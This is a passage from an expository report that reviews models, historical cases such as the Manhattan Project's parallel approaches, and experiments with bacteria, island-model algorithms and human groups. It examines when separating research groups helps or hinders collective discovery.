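The need for variety offsets this. Thomas Edison's electric light combined advances in generating electricity, making filaments and removing gas from sealed containers. To represent such combinations, Derex and colleagues require an inventor who is building on an item at level C to own at least C^r different items. Someone who has followed a single branch to level 5 owns five items, which is enough if r is 1. They need eight if r is 1.3 and thirteen if r is 1.6, so they must get the rest from other branches.

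The undivided population reached the greatest complexity when r was 1, five groups did when r was 1.3, and ten groups did when r was 1.6. The undivided population could preserve complex items, but its members all built on the same advanced ones and ran out of other branches to combine with them. Sixty groups explored different branches but could not preserve complex items. They did not even produce the greatest variety, because there are few different items near the bottom of the tree.

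The groups must also not mix too much. With ten groups and r at 1.6, raising the chance of a visit from 1% to 10% made everyone's items alike and lowered the complexity they reached. Derex and colleagues' result thus supports modular populations with occasional contact, but not disconnected ones, whose members would never acquire items from other groups' branches. The result also depends on r being above 1, which Derex and colleagues assume based on other research about innovation. The model shows how much division would help if invention needs variety, but it cannot show how much variety a particular science needs.

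### When fragmentation only slows a field down

Balietti, Mäs and Helbing reached the opposite conclusion with their model of disciplines that split into schools. Their simulated scientists move around a plane of possible answers, influenced by signals from the correct answer, peers with similar views, and random noise. Fragmentation severely limited progress, but a lack of progress did not cause fragmentation. Disciplines did worst when scientists listened only to peers with views very close to their own, and also did worse when the members of each school became too alike.

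The disagreement comes mainly from different assumptions about what a separate group can contribute. Balietti and colleagues' plane has one correct answer, which attracts every scientist wherever they stand. It has no lower peaks where a united community could get stuck, and no school discovers anything that another will need later, so a school that separates only takes longer to reach the answer. Derex and colleagues' model gives the same result when r is 1 and variety adds nothing to invention. A separate group's work becomes useful to the others only when r is higher.

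The models also differ in whether groups keep learning from each other as they diverge. In Derex and colleagues' model, visitors choose a group at random and learn from it, however unfamiliar its items are. Balietti and colleagues' scientists ignore people whose views are too far from their own. If the visitors did the same, they would learn nothing from the groups on distant branches, which have the items they most need. A field whose schools dismiss each other's work could therefore lose the benefit of its variety even when its problem rewards variety.

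## Speed against reliability when there is a deadline

Separation usually delays a community's final answer, even when it improves that answer. In the 2007 simulations, Zollman counted how many rounds of experiments successful communities needed before every member was more than 99.99% sure of the better treatment. Among all possible networks of six researchers, reliability ranged from about 80% to 90%, and the average time ranged from about 200 to 1,400 rounds. The five fastest networks were complete or had at most three links missing. Some slightly more reliable networks took far longer.

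Adding researchers made complete networks faster, because everyone got more data in each round, but it made cycles slower, because results had to travel further. The difference in speed is therefore largest in big communities. *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* simulated communities of 100 researchers, in which the complete network took about 20 rounds on average and succeeded 99.12% of the time, while the cycle took about 1,977 rounds and never failed. If a round lasts a week, that is about five months for the complete network and 38 years for the cycle, but the cycle prevents about nine failures in every thousand communities.

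### How much time the sparse network needs

Suppose that a community must answer a question by a deadline, and that having no answer counts as a failure. Its chance of success is its reliability, R, multiplied by the chance that it has enough time, T. A sparse network (1) is then better than a dense one (2) only if

R₁T₁ > R₂T₂.

In the 100-researcher case, when the community is certain to have 20 rounds, the cycle is the better choice only if the chance of having 1,977 rounds is above 99%. With the reliabilities of Zollman's communities of ten, 0.97 and 0.89, the required chance falls to about 92%.

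Researchers often don't know their deadline, as in AI alignment, where they disagree about how soon very capable systems will arrive. Suppose the deadline is equally likely to fall in any round the community reaches, and that it is L rounds away on average. The chance of having at least t rounds is then about e^(−t/L), and the sparse network is better only if

t₁ − t₂ < L × ln(R₁/R₂).

For the communities of ten, the logarithm is 0.086, so the cycle's extra rounds must be less than about 9% of the expected time remaining. For the communities of 100, the limit is 0.9%, so the deadline would have to be more than 221,000 rounds away on average, or over 4,000 years at one round a week.

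These calculations treat every run as if it took the average time. If every run on a cycle of 100 took exactly 1,977 rounds, none would meet a deadline of 1,500. If half took 1,000 rounds and half took 2,954, the average would be the same, but half would meet the deadline. A planner therefore needs to know how often a network finishes by the deadline.

The simulations also require more agreement than most decisions need. In the 100-researcher ring, an undecided researcher whose two neighbours are also testing the new treatment sees 3,000 trials per round. They need about 380 rounds on average to become 99.99% sure, but only about 90 to become 90% sure. A hospital might reasonably act at 90%, without waiting for the last member of the ring to be convinced. *An argumentative agent-based model of scientific inquiry* (2016) uses a looser test: a community succeeds if no rival theory has more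 researchers than the best one. A sparse network could pass this test long before all its members agree.

Mistakes may also matter more or less than the rule assumes. If somebody corrects the mistake before the deadline half the time when the complete network of ten settles on the worse treatment, its chance of success rises from 0.89 to 0.945. To match that, the cycle needs a 97% chance of having enough time. But if nobody can undo a wrong decision, and it does five times as much harm as a right one does good, the complete network is worth 0.89 − 5 × 0.11 = 0.34, and a cycle with enough time is worth 0.82. The cycle then needs only a 41% chance of having enough time, provided that running out of time leaves things as they were. The case for slow communication is therefore strongest when people can postpone a decision but can't reverse it.

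Delaying agreement can also do harm when outsiders are trying to mislead the public. *How to Beat Science and Influence People* (2018) adds policy makers who learn from scientists, and a propagandist who gives the policy makers misleading evidence. In at least some cases, policy makers did better when the scientists formed a complete network, even though a slower network was better for the scientists' own beliefs. The scientists in the complete network agreed sooner, which left the propagandist less time.

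The sparse network's advantage may come partly from deciding slowly. *Quantifying the impact of network structure on speed and accuracy* (2019) simulated collective decisions with a weak signal favouring one option and random noise. Slower decisions were more accurate, but network structure made little difference to accuracy once the networks were adjusted to decide at the same speed. A well-connected community might therefore do as well as a sparse one if it waited for more evidence. This result is only suggestive for the bandit model, where a community that abandons an option also stops gathering evidence about it.

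### Separate first, exchange later

A community can work in separate groups and then bring them together to choose, but the deadline may come before they meet. In the earlier example of two disconnected triangles, both found the better treatment 49% of the time, and only one did another 42% of the time. If a successful triangle can persuade the other once they meet, the community's chance of success is 0.49 + 0.42q, where q is the chance that they meet in time. If one united group of six would succeed 80% of the time, starting apart is better only when q is above about 74%.

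Groups that pool their evidence too early can lose the benefit of having been separated. Suppose both triangles start with even odds on the new treatment. The first has collected evidence that favours it by 3 to 1, and the second has given up after evidence against it of 5 to 1. If they pool their evidence now, the odds are 3 to 5 and everybody gives up. If they wait until the first triangle's evidence favours the treatment by 50 to 1, the second's is still only 5 to 1 against, because it stopped testing, and the pooled odds are 10 to 1 in favour. The groups should therefore stay apart long enough for the evidence for a good option to outweigh the other group's evidence against it, but leave time to act on the result.

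Intermittent contact alone does not achieve this. In *Temporal Network Epistemology* (2022), communities whose links formed and disappeared over time were less likely than most of the fixed networks to reach the correct consensus in the time allowed. Wrong consensus was very rare and occurred only in the complete network on the harder problems, so the changing networks failed because they ran out of time. Changing contacts still helped, because people who moved between contacts could carry opinions from one part of the network to another. When the modellers froze the links at a single moment, the community was very unlikely to reach any consensus.

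### Leaving the experiments to others

In the bandit simulations, researchers stop testing an option because bad results discourage them. They may also stop because they expect somebody else to test it. Manso and Pourbabaee (2026), in *The Impact of Connectivity on the Production and Diffusion of Knowledge*, study this temptation to leave the testing to others. Their model has only two periods, so anything people learn after the second is useless.

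In the first period, each person chooses between a safe method that yields nothing and a new one that may be good or bad. They then see their contacts' results and choose again in the second period. A bad method never succeeds, so a single success proves the new method is good. Unlike Zollman's researchers, these people look ahead and will accept a likely loss in the first period if what they learn is valuable enough in the second.

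Suppose the new method has a 60% chance of being good, and a good method succeeds half the time. A success gains 1 and a failure loses 0.5. On average, trying the method loses 0.05, but someone who knows it is good gains 0.25 by using it. If both periods count equally and the population is large, Manso and Pourbabaee's formulas give the following results. The payoffs are averages over the two periods.

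| Average number of contacts | Share who experiment by choice | Average payoff | Share that would be best for everyone | Average payoff with that share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0.013 | 100% | 0.013 |
| 1 | 81% | 0.025 | 100% | 0.027 |
| 4 | 20% | 0.025 | 81% | 0.046 |
| 8 | 10% | 0.025 | 58% | 0.055 |

More contacts greatly reduce experimentation, but the average payoff does not fall, because each experiment reaches more people. Between one contact and eight, the two effects cancel exactly. If the method is good, a person has a one in three chance of hearing about a success from someone else, however many contacts they have.

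Cutting the average number of contacts from eight to one would therefore produce eight times as many experiments without raising the average payoff. Keeping eight contacts and getting 58% of people to experiment would more than double it. The model thus supports paying for experiments rather than restricting communication, as Wu and O'Connor recommended for other reasons.

Dense networks are less beneficial in small groups. If each person either experiments or doesn't, rather than experimenting with some probability, one extra link can lead someone to stop experimenting, which lowers the group's total payoff. Manso and Pourbabaee also cite work by Board and Meyer-ter-Vehn in which the total payoff rises with network density up to a point and then falls. Their own result for large populations may therefore depend on having just two periods or on how they model the network.

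In this model, time pressure makes people less willing to experiment. If the second period counts for 40% of the total instead of half, nobody in the example tries the new method, however many contacts they have. A community facing a close deadline may need to assign people to unpromising options, because fewer will choose them on their own.

### Parallel development

Economists who studied weapons development in the 1950s and 1960s asked when assigning people this way was worthwhile. Nelson (1959), in *The Economics of Parallel R and D Efforts*, advised the US Air Force to run competing projects during the early, cheap stages of development. The advice applied best when the Air Force wanted a large technical advance, did not know which design would work, and could build prototypes for much less than the cost of the whole system.

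*Parallel R&D Paths Revisited* (Scherer, 2011) recounts a worked example that Nelson published in 1961 and adds an alternative that Nelson had left out. The Air Force wants a new fighter aircraft. Each prototype costs $10 million and takes 20 months to build and test. There is a 40% chance that the design is good and needs another $50 million and 20 months, and a 60% chance that it needs another $100 million and 50 months. Nelson compared different numbers of prototypes built at the same time. Scherer's alternative is to build and test one prototype at a time, starting another only if the previous one disappoints, up to a maximum of three.

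| Strategy | Expected cost | Expected time | Total if each month costs $1 million | Total if each month costs $0.25 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One prototype | $90.0 million | 58.0 months | $148.0 million | $104.5 million |
| Two at once | $88.0 million | 50.8 months | $138.8 million | $100.7 million |
| Three at once | $90.8 million | 46.5 months | $137.3 million | $102.4 million |
| Four at once | $96.5 million | 43.9 months | $140.4 million | $107.5 million |
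| Up to three in turn | $80.4 million | 65.7 months | $146.1 million | $96.8 million |

Trying the designs one at a time is the best of these strategies when delay does little harm, but building three at once is better when delay does serious harm. A deadline can therefore be a reason to pursue more approaches at once, though it is usually a reason to avoid slow communication.

Nelson's strategy works only if somebody compares all the test results after 20 months. Otherwise, the Air Force would pay for three prototypes and still have only a 40% chance of continuing with a good design, instead of 78%. Scherer adds that the case for running projects in parallel is stronger when people can apply lessons from one project to another while both are under way. If they can learn only from finished projects, there is a stronger case for running the projects one after another.

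The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, is the standard historical example. A bomb needed either uranium-235, which is hard to separate from ordinary uranium, or plutonium, which has to be made in a reactor. According to the Department of Energy (2010), the project's scientific leaders considered three ways of separating uranium and one of making plutonium in May 1942. They had no clear favourite, so they recommended pursuing all four as fast as possible. James Conant, one of the project's leaders, warned that by dropping a method they might be "betting on the slower horse unconsciously". In November they cancelled one of the four, the centrifuge, because its parts kept failing in trials, and took the other three directly to full-scale production.

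The designers of the bomb also pursued more than one approach, as Lenfle (2011) describes in *The strategy of parallel approaches in projects with unforeseeable uncertainty*. Most of them worked on a gun that would fire one piece of nuclear material into another, while a small group studied implosion, in which explosives crush a plutonium core. In 1944, measurements on the first plutonium from a reactor showed that the gun would never work with it. Robert Oppenheimer, who directed the Los Alamos laboratory, reorganised it around implosion in two weeks. Everyone else could join the implosion work quickly because the small group had continued it and the bad news spread fast. In Zollman's model, news that spreads this fast can end work on a good option, but here the leaders decided who worked on what. Oppenheimer also made sure the laboratory could resume work on the plutonium gun within a month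 if the measurements proved wrong.

Los Alamos held a weekly colloquium for all its staff, and its scientists wanted information to circulate as efficiently as possible. The colloquium is weaker evidence for the value of exchange than it seems, because General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, thought it served mainly to maintain morale. Few people besides Groves and Oppenheimer had an overall view of the project. The case supports quick exchange within a laboratory and between the separate efforts and whoever allocates the staff, which does not require a complete network. The project is also a single success, and its budget was almost unlimited. OSTI, the Department of Energy's information office, puts the government's eventual investment at more than $2 billion.

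One method did develop largely apart from the others. President Roosevelt had excluded the Navy from the bomb project, but the Navy paid the physicist Philip Abelson to study uranium enrichment by thermal diffusion, mainly for use in submarines. OSTI's *The Navy and Thermal Diffusion* relates that in 1942 the bomb project's leaders judged the process too slow to make a major contribution. A review in early 1943 concluded that the work should expand but should not replace gaseous diffusion, one of the project's own methods, which had a firmer theoretical basis. By the spring of 1944, both of the project's separation methods were in serious trouble. Groves had not kept up with the Navy's progress and learned of it from a letter by Oppenheimer, who suggested feeding Abelson's slightly enriched uranium into one of the project's own plants. Groves gave a contractor 90 days to get a thermal diffusion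 plant running with 2,142 separation columns, compared with 100 in Abelson's. The three methods eventually worked in sequence, each enriching the uranium further. Separate funding had kept Abelson's method going after the main project passed it over, but the method could help only once the two groups were in contact, and by then Groves had little time left to build the plant.

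## Separated populations in biology and in evolutionary computation

The Navy's enrichment work gained from groups that developed apart and later came into contact. Biologists have argued since the 1930s about whether species can gain in the same way. Natural selection favours whatever reproduces best now, so a species on a rugged landscape tends to climb the nearest peak and stay there. The geneticist Sewall Wright thought that a species could escape that peak if it consisted of many small groups with a little migration between them. In this report's terms, such a species is modular but not disconnected.

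### Wright's three phases

Wright published this idea, the shifting-balance theory, in mathematical form in 1931 and in words in 1932. According to Discover's *Sewall Wright & the Shifting Balance Theory (part II)*, the division into three phases was a later development. Coyne, Barton and Turelli (1997), in *A Critique of Sewall Wright's Shifting Balance Theory of Evolution*, describe the phases as follows:

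1. Genetic drift, meaning chance changes in which genes get passed on, makes a local group less fit and carries it into a valley between two peaks.
2. Selection within the group carries it up the new peak.
3. Groups on higher peaks send out more migrants, and their genes spread through the species.

Drift can oppose selection only in small groups. Suppose a gene has two versions, and individuals with two copies of the same version have a fitness of 1, while those with one of each have a fitness of 1 − s. To switch from one version to the other, a group must pass through a mixed state in which its average fitness is 1 − s/2. The chance that a group of N individuals reaches that state is proportional to (1 − s/2)^(2N), or about e^(−Ns). If s is 0.05, this factor is 0.37 for a group of 20 and 0.00005 for a group of 200.

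The first two phases also need little migration, because newcomers keep bringing back the old version of the gene. The third needs enough migration to carry the new version elsewhere. Let m be the share of a group that immigrants replace in each generation. A common rule of thumb is that drift can separate groups only if they receive no more than about one migrant per generation, so Nm must be below 1. Coyne and colleagues explain that selection alone cannot carry a new peak from group to group if m is smaller than s. Together, these conditions require

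s < m < 1/N,

which is possible only if Ns is below 1. But selection is then too weak to do much within a group, which undermines the second phase. With s at 0.05 and groups of 200, the third phase needs more than ten migrants per generation and the first tolerates about one.

A chain reaction can get around this conflict. A few migrants may by chance shift a neighbouring group to the new state, and each group that switches makes the next switch more likely. Coyne and colleagues accept that this process can strongly favour the better peak, but it works well only for intermediate values of Ns and Nm. In their model, too, intermediate migration could give the highest average fitness, but only under a limited range of conditions.

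### The dispute over the theory

Coyne and colleagues doubt that the process explains much of evolution, although they do not say it is impossible. One reason for their doubt is that populations can often reach a new peak without crossing a valley. Suppose birds with small or large bills eat well while those with medium bills do not. A population whose average bill size is medium may still do well if it contains many birds with small bills and many with large ones, so selection alone can move the average from small to large. A change in the environment can also temporarily remove a valley.

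Their more serious objection concerns the third phase. Drift is most likely to find new peaks in the thinly populated margins of a species' range, but most migrants travel outwards from the crowded centre. Small gaps in the population can stop a new peak from spreading, whereas a gene that is useful everywhere crosses them easily. Advances from different groups are also hard to combine, because sexual reproduction breaks up the sets of genes each one depends on. Coyne and colleagues found no convincing case in nature of an adaptation that had gone through all three phases. Breeding experiments also failed to show that selection works better in divided populations than in large undivided ones.

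Michael Wade and Charles Goodnight replied in 1998 that many species do live in scattered groups that die out and are replaced. They argued that drift within a small group can turn interactions between genes into differences that selection can act on, so small groups may adapt to local conditions better than Wright's critics assumed. This answers the objection that small groups adapt poorly, but it does less to explain how a local advance would spread to the whole species.

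Coyne and colleagues rebutted this and another reply in 2000. In *Teaching Evolution*, Coyne gives his "biased estimation" that the critique reduced enthusiasm for the theory, and recalls that Wright's colleague James Crow stopped accepting it as a result. The critics treat ordinary selection in a large population as the default explanation and would credit Wright's process only where that explanation fails. Plutynski examines this appeal to simplicity in *Parsimony and the Fisher–Wright debate*. Nobody can reconstruct most evolutionary paths in enough detail to tell the two explanations apart, so the choice of default largely determines which one is accepted.

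Wright's theory is thus a weak foundation for claims about research communities. But as Coyne and colleagues point out, competition between diverged groups might still take a species to a higher peak, whether the groups diverged through drift or selection. Groups might simply climb different peaks from a common starting point and compare results later, as the three researchers did when they searched alone before copying.

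### Bacteria with near and distant neighbours

Joshua Nahum and colleagues tested this narrower claim with the gut bacterium *Escherichia coli* in an experiment published in 2015. Nahum (2013), *Enhancing Evolution*, describes the experiment's design. Each population occupied a plate of 96 wells, all started with the same strain. That strain carried mutations that reduced its fitness and had to grow in a low dose of an antibiotic, so it had much room to improve and possibly several fitness peaks within reach.

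Every 12 hours, the experimenters moved a fortieth of each well's contents to fresh broth. Each well then had a one in three chance of receiving bacteria from one other well, which was one of the four adjacent wells in the restricted treatment and could be anywhere on the plate in the unrestricted treatment. The experiment ran for 36 transfers (18 days, or roughly 190 generations), with five plates per treatment.

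Both treatments had the same amount of migration and differed only in where the migrants came from. If adjacent wells count as linked, the restricted plate has 192 of 4,560 possible links, a density of 4%. It is a sparse, connected network with no separate groups, much like Lazer and Friedman's lattice.

The experimenters measured fitness by growing samples of the evolved bacteria in competition with the original strain. After 12 transfers (day 6), bacteria from the restricted plates were significantly less fit than those from the unrestricted plates (p = 0.015). After 36 transfers (day 18), they were significantly fitter (p = 0.015), so stopping the experiment on day 6 would have led to the opposite conclusion. Nahum calls this reversal the tortoise–hare pattern. The bacteria from the restricted plates had also accumulated more mutations by day 18 (p = 0.045), which suggests that they had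 reached more distant peaks.

Nahum also simulated 96 groups of 1,000 organisms on NK landscapes with 15 digits. When K was 0, which makes the landscape smooth, restricted migration only delayed adaptation. When K was above 3, populations with restricted migration ended up fitter. These simulations matter because nobody had mapped the bacteria's landscape. Nahum inferred that it was rugged because the slower populations overtook the faster ones. The bacterial result therefore fits the theory that separation helps on rugged landscapes, but is not an independent test of it.

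*Accelerated evolution in networked metapopulations of Pseudomonas aeruginosa* cites six studies of microbes in which dividing a population usually slowed adaptation, and names Nahum and colleagues' experiment as the one exception. In one of the six, yeast became fitter with more migration. Some of these organisms may have had smoother landscapes, and others may have had too little time to benefit from division, since a divided population falls behind an undivided one at first even on a rugged landscape.

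The *Pseudomonas* experiment found a different advantage, in speed. In one arrangement, four groups of bacteria all exchanged migrants with one another. In the other, a star, three groups exchanged migrants only with a central fourth. Over about 100 generations, small populations adapted up to 1.5 times as fast in the star, while large populations did equally well in both arrangements. This is probably because a small population can easily lose a rare useful mutation by chance, and the central group gathers such mutations and passes them on. The centre mostly spreads mutations that really are better, whereas the farmers whom everybody watched in Bala and Goyal's model did harm by spreading misleading results. The star's faster adaptation does not show that separation leads to higher peaks.

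### Islands in a computer

Wright's theory requires a combination of group size and migration that may be rare in nature, but a programmer can choose both. In evolutionary computation, a program keeps a population of possible solutions to a problem, makes random changes to them and retains the better ones. Nahum traces the idea of dividing such a population to a suggestion by Bossert in 1967. Engineers have since used divided populations to design circuits, trading models and schedules.

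The usual form is the island model, which *The Benefits of Population Diversity in Evolutionary Algorithms* (2018) sets out as follows:

1. Divide the solutions into separate populations, called islands, and decide which islands are neighbours.
2. In each generation, create altered copies of the solutions on every island and select among them, without reference to other islands.
3. After a fixed number of generations, called the migration interval, send copies of selected solutions to neighbouring islands.
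4. On each island, select among residents and immigrants, then return to step 2.

An island stuck on a poor solution can thus receive a better one and continue from there. Jörg Lässig and Dirk Sudholt proved that this can make an enormous difference on a problem they built for the purpose. A solution is a string of zeros and ones, divided into blocks. In the first block, the score is the length of the opening run of identical digits, so 1110 and 0001 both score 3. But a run of zeros stops adding to the score at a certain length, while a run of ones can fill the block and open the next one. A program that has built a long run of zeros is trapped, because it can only improve by changing all of them at once.

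Each block therefore presents a choice between options that look equally good at the time, and the choice is almost impossible to reverse. Members of a single population tend to make the same choice, because one kind of solution soon takes over by chance. Suppose there are ten blocks, with a 50% chance of choosing wrongly on each. The table gives the chance that at least one solution makes the right choice on all ten. In the last row, every island copies a successful island after each block, and the islands then choose independently on the next.

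| Arrangement | With 4 islands | With 10 islands |
|---|---|---|
| One population that makes every choice together | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Islands that never communicate | 0.4% | 1.0% |
| Islands that communicate after each block | 52% | 99% |

Complete isolation is barely better than complete unity here, because a single island has to be right ten times in a row. With exchange, only one island has to be right at each step. *Adaptive Population Models for Offspring Populations and Parallel Evolutionary Algorithms* (2011) describes the formal result that the time needed grows polynomially with the length of the problem for islands that alternate between separation and exchange, but exponentially for a single population or isolated islands.

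The timing of exchanges matters as much as separation. If islands exchange solutions before the run of zeros has stopped earning points, a solution heading for the trap may score as well as the right one and replace it. Communities that pool their evidence too early can make the same mistake. The islands also need time apart after each exchange, because it copies the later blocks along with the successful one. Random changes gradually make those unused digits differ again, so the islands do not all settle on the same pattern in the next block.

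The theorem's conditions are much stricter than the table's. They allow ten blocks only if the string has at least 17 trillion digits, and the comparison covers single populations only up to a certain size. These conditions were chosen to make a proof possible, and islands may well help on much shorter strings, but the theorem does not show how often practical problems have this structure.

Lässig and Sudholt's second example is closer to an ordinary problem. A program has to find a route that uses every connection exactly once in a network of two loops that meet at one junction. It builds the route piece by piece. When the route first reaches the junction, there is a one in three chance that it continues in a way that greatly slows the rest of the search. If m is the number of connections, the program takes time of the order of m³ after a good choice and m⁴ after a bad one.

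With λ islands that rarely communicate, all of them choose badly with probability 3^(−λ), so the expected time is of the order of

m³ + 3^(−λ)m⁴.

For a network with 729 connections, six islands are enough to make the second term as small as the first. If the islands communicate too often, the first one to reach the junction can spread its choice to all the others before they have made their own. The gain from extra islands is then logarithmic at best.

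In this problem, islands that never communicate do as well as those that communicate rarely, because there is only one important choice and the program needs only one island to finish. Islands need to communicate when a problem has many such choices in a row, each building on the last. A research field that faces a single choice could therefore let its groups work alone and adopt the most successful result, but a field that needs a long series of advances has to bring its groups together repeatedly.

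Practical success with islands is harder to interpret than these proofs. Whitley, Rana and Heckendorn suggested in 1999 that common test problems might make the method look better than it is, because many consist of parts that a program can solve separately. One island can solve one part while a second solves another, and combining their solutions solves both parts. Where the parts depend heavily on each other, half of one good solution may be useless when combined with half of another, much as with Wright's gene combinations.

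A program can also adjust the migration interval as it runs. *Theory of Parameter Control for Discrete Black-Box Optimization* (2018) describes two rules by Mambrini and Sudholt that double an island's wait before its next exchange if it has neither found nor received an improvement. After an improvement, one rule halves the wait and the other cuts it to a single generation. Both rules therefore increase contact when an island improves, which spreads good solutions quickly. In the route problem, however, they would probably spread the first island's choice before the others had reached the junction.

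### Programs that write programs

In 2023, Google DeepMind published FunSearch, a system that applied islands to short programs written by a language model. A separate program ran and scored them, and FunSearch kept them on separate islands. It gave the model good programs from one island, asked for a better version and stored the new program on the same island. Every four hours, it deleted the programs on the worse half of the islands and restarted each of those islands with the best program from a surviving one. Its discoveries included a set of 512 points in the eight-dimensional version of a puzzle called the cap set problem, where the previous record was 496.

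AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, can change much longer programs. It preserves variety both by using islands and by keeping the best programs of several different kinds, even if some score lower than others. Its developers switched off some features to see which mattered. Results became worse when they removed the entire evolutionary process, so that the model always started from the same initial program. This shows that building on earlier programs helps, but because the test removed far more than the islands, it does not show whether a single population with the same computing budget would have done as well.

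### Where research differs

All these systems compare solutions on one accepted scale, such as growth in a broth or the size of a set of points, which rival schools of researchers may not have. FunSearch can delete half its islands because the scores clearly show which half is worse. If a field closed its lowest-ranked groups whenever a funder reviewed them, it would lose approaches that needed more time, including any slow starters like Nahum's restricted bacteria. A laboratory that adopts a rival's method can also return to its old one, because it keeps its notebooks and skills, whereas an island that replaces its only resident with an immigrant loses that resident permanently.

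Researchers can also learn from a failure without copying the approach that failed. Migration in an island model carries solutions, but no record of what went wrong elsewhere. On the ten-block problem, a group that could recognise a trap, return to the last choice and take the other branch would need at most ten corrections, and would not need islands. Published failures can give researchers some of this ability. The island models therefore overestimate the value of separation where mistakes are easy to recognise and reverse. They are more useful where a wrong choice commits a group to years of training or expensive equipment.

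However, researchers who read about other groups may abandon a good approach after merely hearing of someone else's bad results, as in Zollman's simulations. Bacteria do not face this danger, because a strain in one well keeps growing whatever happens in the next well, unless better bacteria arrive. The biological and computational evidence mostly concerns a different danger, that everyone adopts the same good approach too early and nobody looks for a better one.

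Wright needed drift because natural selection works against changes that make a population less fit, even temporarily. Researchers may spend several years on a method that performs poorly because they expect it to improve, and they can do so without losing touch with everyone else. They can also choose which parts of two approaches to combine, whereas sexual reproduction shuffles genes at random. Coyne and colleagues' main objection, that separate advances are hard to bring together, is therefore weaker for research, provided that somebody understands both approaches well enough to see which parts fit together.

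Evolution and computer searches can also tolerate far more waste than science can. On the ten-block problem, about half the islands go wrong at every step, which wastes only computing time. Few scientific questions have ten capable groups working on them, let alone 96. With four groups, the chance of getting through all ten choices falls to about one in two, even with well-timed exchange. If two of the four choose alike because they share training or a data set, the field effectively has three islands, and the chance drops to 26%.

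## Experiments with connected and separated groups

A simulated island adopts whichever solution scores higher because it is programmed to. People may overlook a colleague's better answer, copy only part of it, or stop searching once somebody else is doing well. Experimenters have studied what people do by seating volunteers at computers, controlling who could see whose work, and comparing how well the groups solved a problem.

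### Searching a hidden map

Mason, Jones and Goldstone (2008), in *Propagation of innovations in networked groups*, asked people to guess numbers that were scored by a hidden rule. Players saw their own scores and their neighbours' guesses and scores. Groups tended to converge on one solution even when another was equally good. Networks made of cliques (small groups whose members are all linked) did better on problems that rewarded broad exploration, while networks with more long-range links did better on problems that needed less of it. This fits Lazer and Friedman's simulations, in which networks that spread information slowly found better solutions on rugged landscapes.

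Winter Mason and Duncan Watts tested the same idea on a rugged problem in *Collaborative Learning in Networks* (2012) and got the opposite result. Groups of 16 people searched a two-dimensional map with one highest peak and several lower ones. In each of 15 rounds, everyone chose a point, learned its score, and saw the choices and scores of three neighbours. Mason and Watts used eight networks, in which the average number of steps between two people ranged from 2.20 to 3.87. Groups scored higher in networks with fewer steps between people on average.

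He, Kuhlman and Deng (2026), in *Collaborative Spatial Learning with Multi-LLM Agents in Networked Social Experiments*, reanalysed 232 of these games. Each additional step in a network's average route was associated with a loss of 4.65 points per choice, or about 8 points between the networks with the shortest and longest average routes. The effect was clear when they treated every game as a separate observation (p = 0.010), but less clear when they used one average for each of the eight networks (p = 0.082).

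These earnings add up the points from every round, so a group that finds the peak early earns more than one that finds it late. *Problem Complexity in Parallel Problem Solving* (2014) reports that Mason and Watts found no significant difference between the networks in the probability of success. Short routes therefore helped mainly by saving time, and the experiment is weak evidence that they make a group more likely to find the best answer.

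Mason and Watts gave everybody three neighbours in all eight networks, so each network had 24 of 120 possible links, a density of 20%. Their experiment therefore did not compare dense networks with sparse ones. The networks with long routes were generally more clustered, so the groups that did badly were modular rather than merely sparse. Shore, Bernstein and Lazer (2015), in *Facts and Figuring*, use this clustering to reconcile the experiment with Lazer and Friedman's model. They argue that clustering went with less exploration in both, perhaps because people readily adopt a solution that several of their contacts already share. On this reading, the result is evidence against close-knit groups but not against sparse contact in general.

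Mason (2011) also described a social dilemma in a game of this kind. Individuals did better by exploiting solutions that others had found, but the group did better if its members explored. The simulated scientists in Kummerfeld and Zollman's model have the same incentive to exploit what others find.

### Discoveries that depend on earlier ones

In *Partial connectivity increases cultural accumulation within groups*, Derex and Boyd (2016) designed a task in which players had to build on what they had already found. Over 72 trials, 144 students in Montpellier worked in groups of six to develop a remedy for a virtual virus. In each trial, a player had 25 seconds to combine three ingredients and then saw the remedy's score.

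The six starting ingredients allowed 56 combinations. Two of these also gave the player a new ingredient, either A1 or B1. Remedies containing A1 could lead to A2 and then A3, and those containing B1 to B2 and then B3. Scores rose along both routes, but nobody could get past the third level without combining A3 with B3, and the players did not know any of this.

Derex and Boyd compared 12 connected groups with 12 separated groups. In the connected groups, players saw the remedies of the other five members after every trial. Each separated group consisted of three pairs, and for the first 36 trials players saw only their partner's remedies. After that, one player at a time joined another pair for three trials, then returned to their own pair for three trials before the next visit began. Each player made one visit, so the pairs were disconnected for half the experiment and in occasional contact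 for the rest.

| Discovery | Connected groups | Separated groups |
|---|---|---|
| A3 | 6 of 12 (50%) | 11 of 12 (91.7%) |
| B3 | 4 of 12 (33.3%) | 8 of 12 (66.7%) |
| Both A3 and B3 | 0 of 12 | 7 of 12 (58.3%) |

All seven groups that found both went on to the fourth level. If separation made no difference, a gap as large as seven to none would arise by chance about 0.5% of the time. The connected groups scored higher early on, but they reached their best remedy after 35 trials on average and did not improve on it in the remaining 37.

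The connected groups stopped improving because their members copied success so quickly. In almost 70% of cases, players adopted a useful new ingredient within two trials of its discovery. Once a whole group was using A2, for example, anyone who went back to look for B1 scored lower in the meantime, which reduced their earnings because players were paid according to their cumulative score. Players in the separated groups copied in the same way, but a success reached only one other person at first, so different pairs could advance along different routes.

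Separation did not guarantee variety. In three of the five separated groups that failed, all three pairs had followed the same route and had nothing to combine. That is about what chance would produce, because three pairs choosing independently between two equally likely routes will all choose the same one a quarter of the time. A shared bias makes this more common. Derex and Boyd suspect that players liked to combine warm-coloured ingredients, which would explain why more groups found A3 than B3. If this preference gave each pair an 80% chance of taking route A, all three would choose the same route 52% of the time. Contact could also destroy variety. In two groups, pairs began on different routes, but they learned from a visit that one pair was ahead, and the others switched to its route.

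The task guarantees that variety helps, as Derex and colleagues' later model does when invention needs many different items. The experiment's real finding is that members did not supply the variety themselves in any of the 12 connected groups. However, they had little chance to organise it, because Derex and Boyd did not allow them to talk and nobody had told them that the two routes would eventually meet. Six researchers who suspected that the routes would meet could agree to put three people on each and still read each other's results.

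### Why the two experiments disagree

Derex and Boyd attribute the conflict with Mason and Watts's findings to the different structures of the two problems. On Mason and Watts's map, a player could move from any point to any other in a single round, so a group stuck on a low peak could escape whenever one member tried a distant point that turned out to be higher. In the remedy task, players could reach the best combinations only after a series of earlier discoveries. A player who left an advanced route had to start again near the bottom of the other one, so a group could not escape in a single move.

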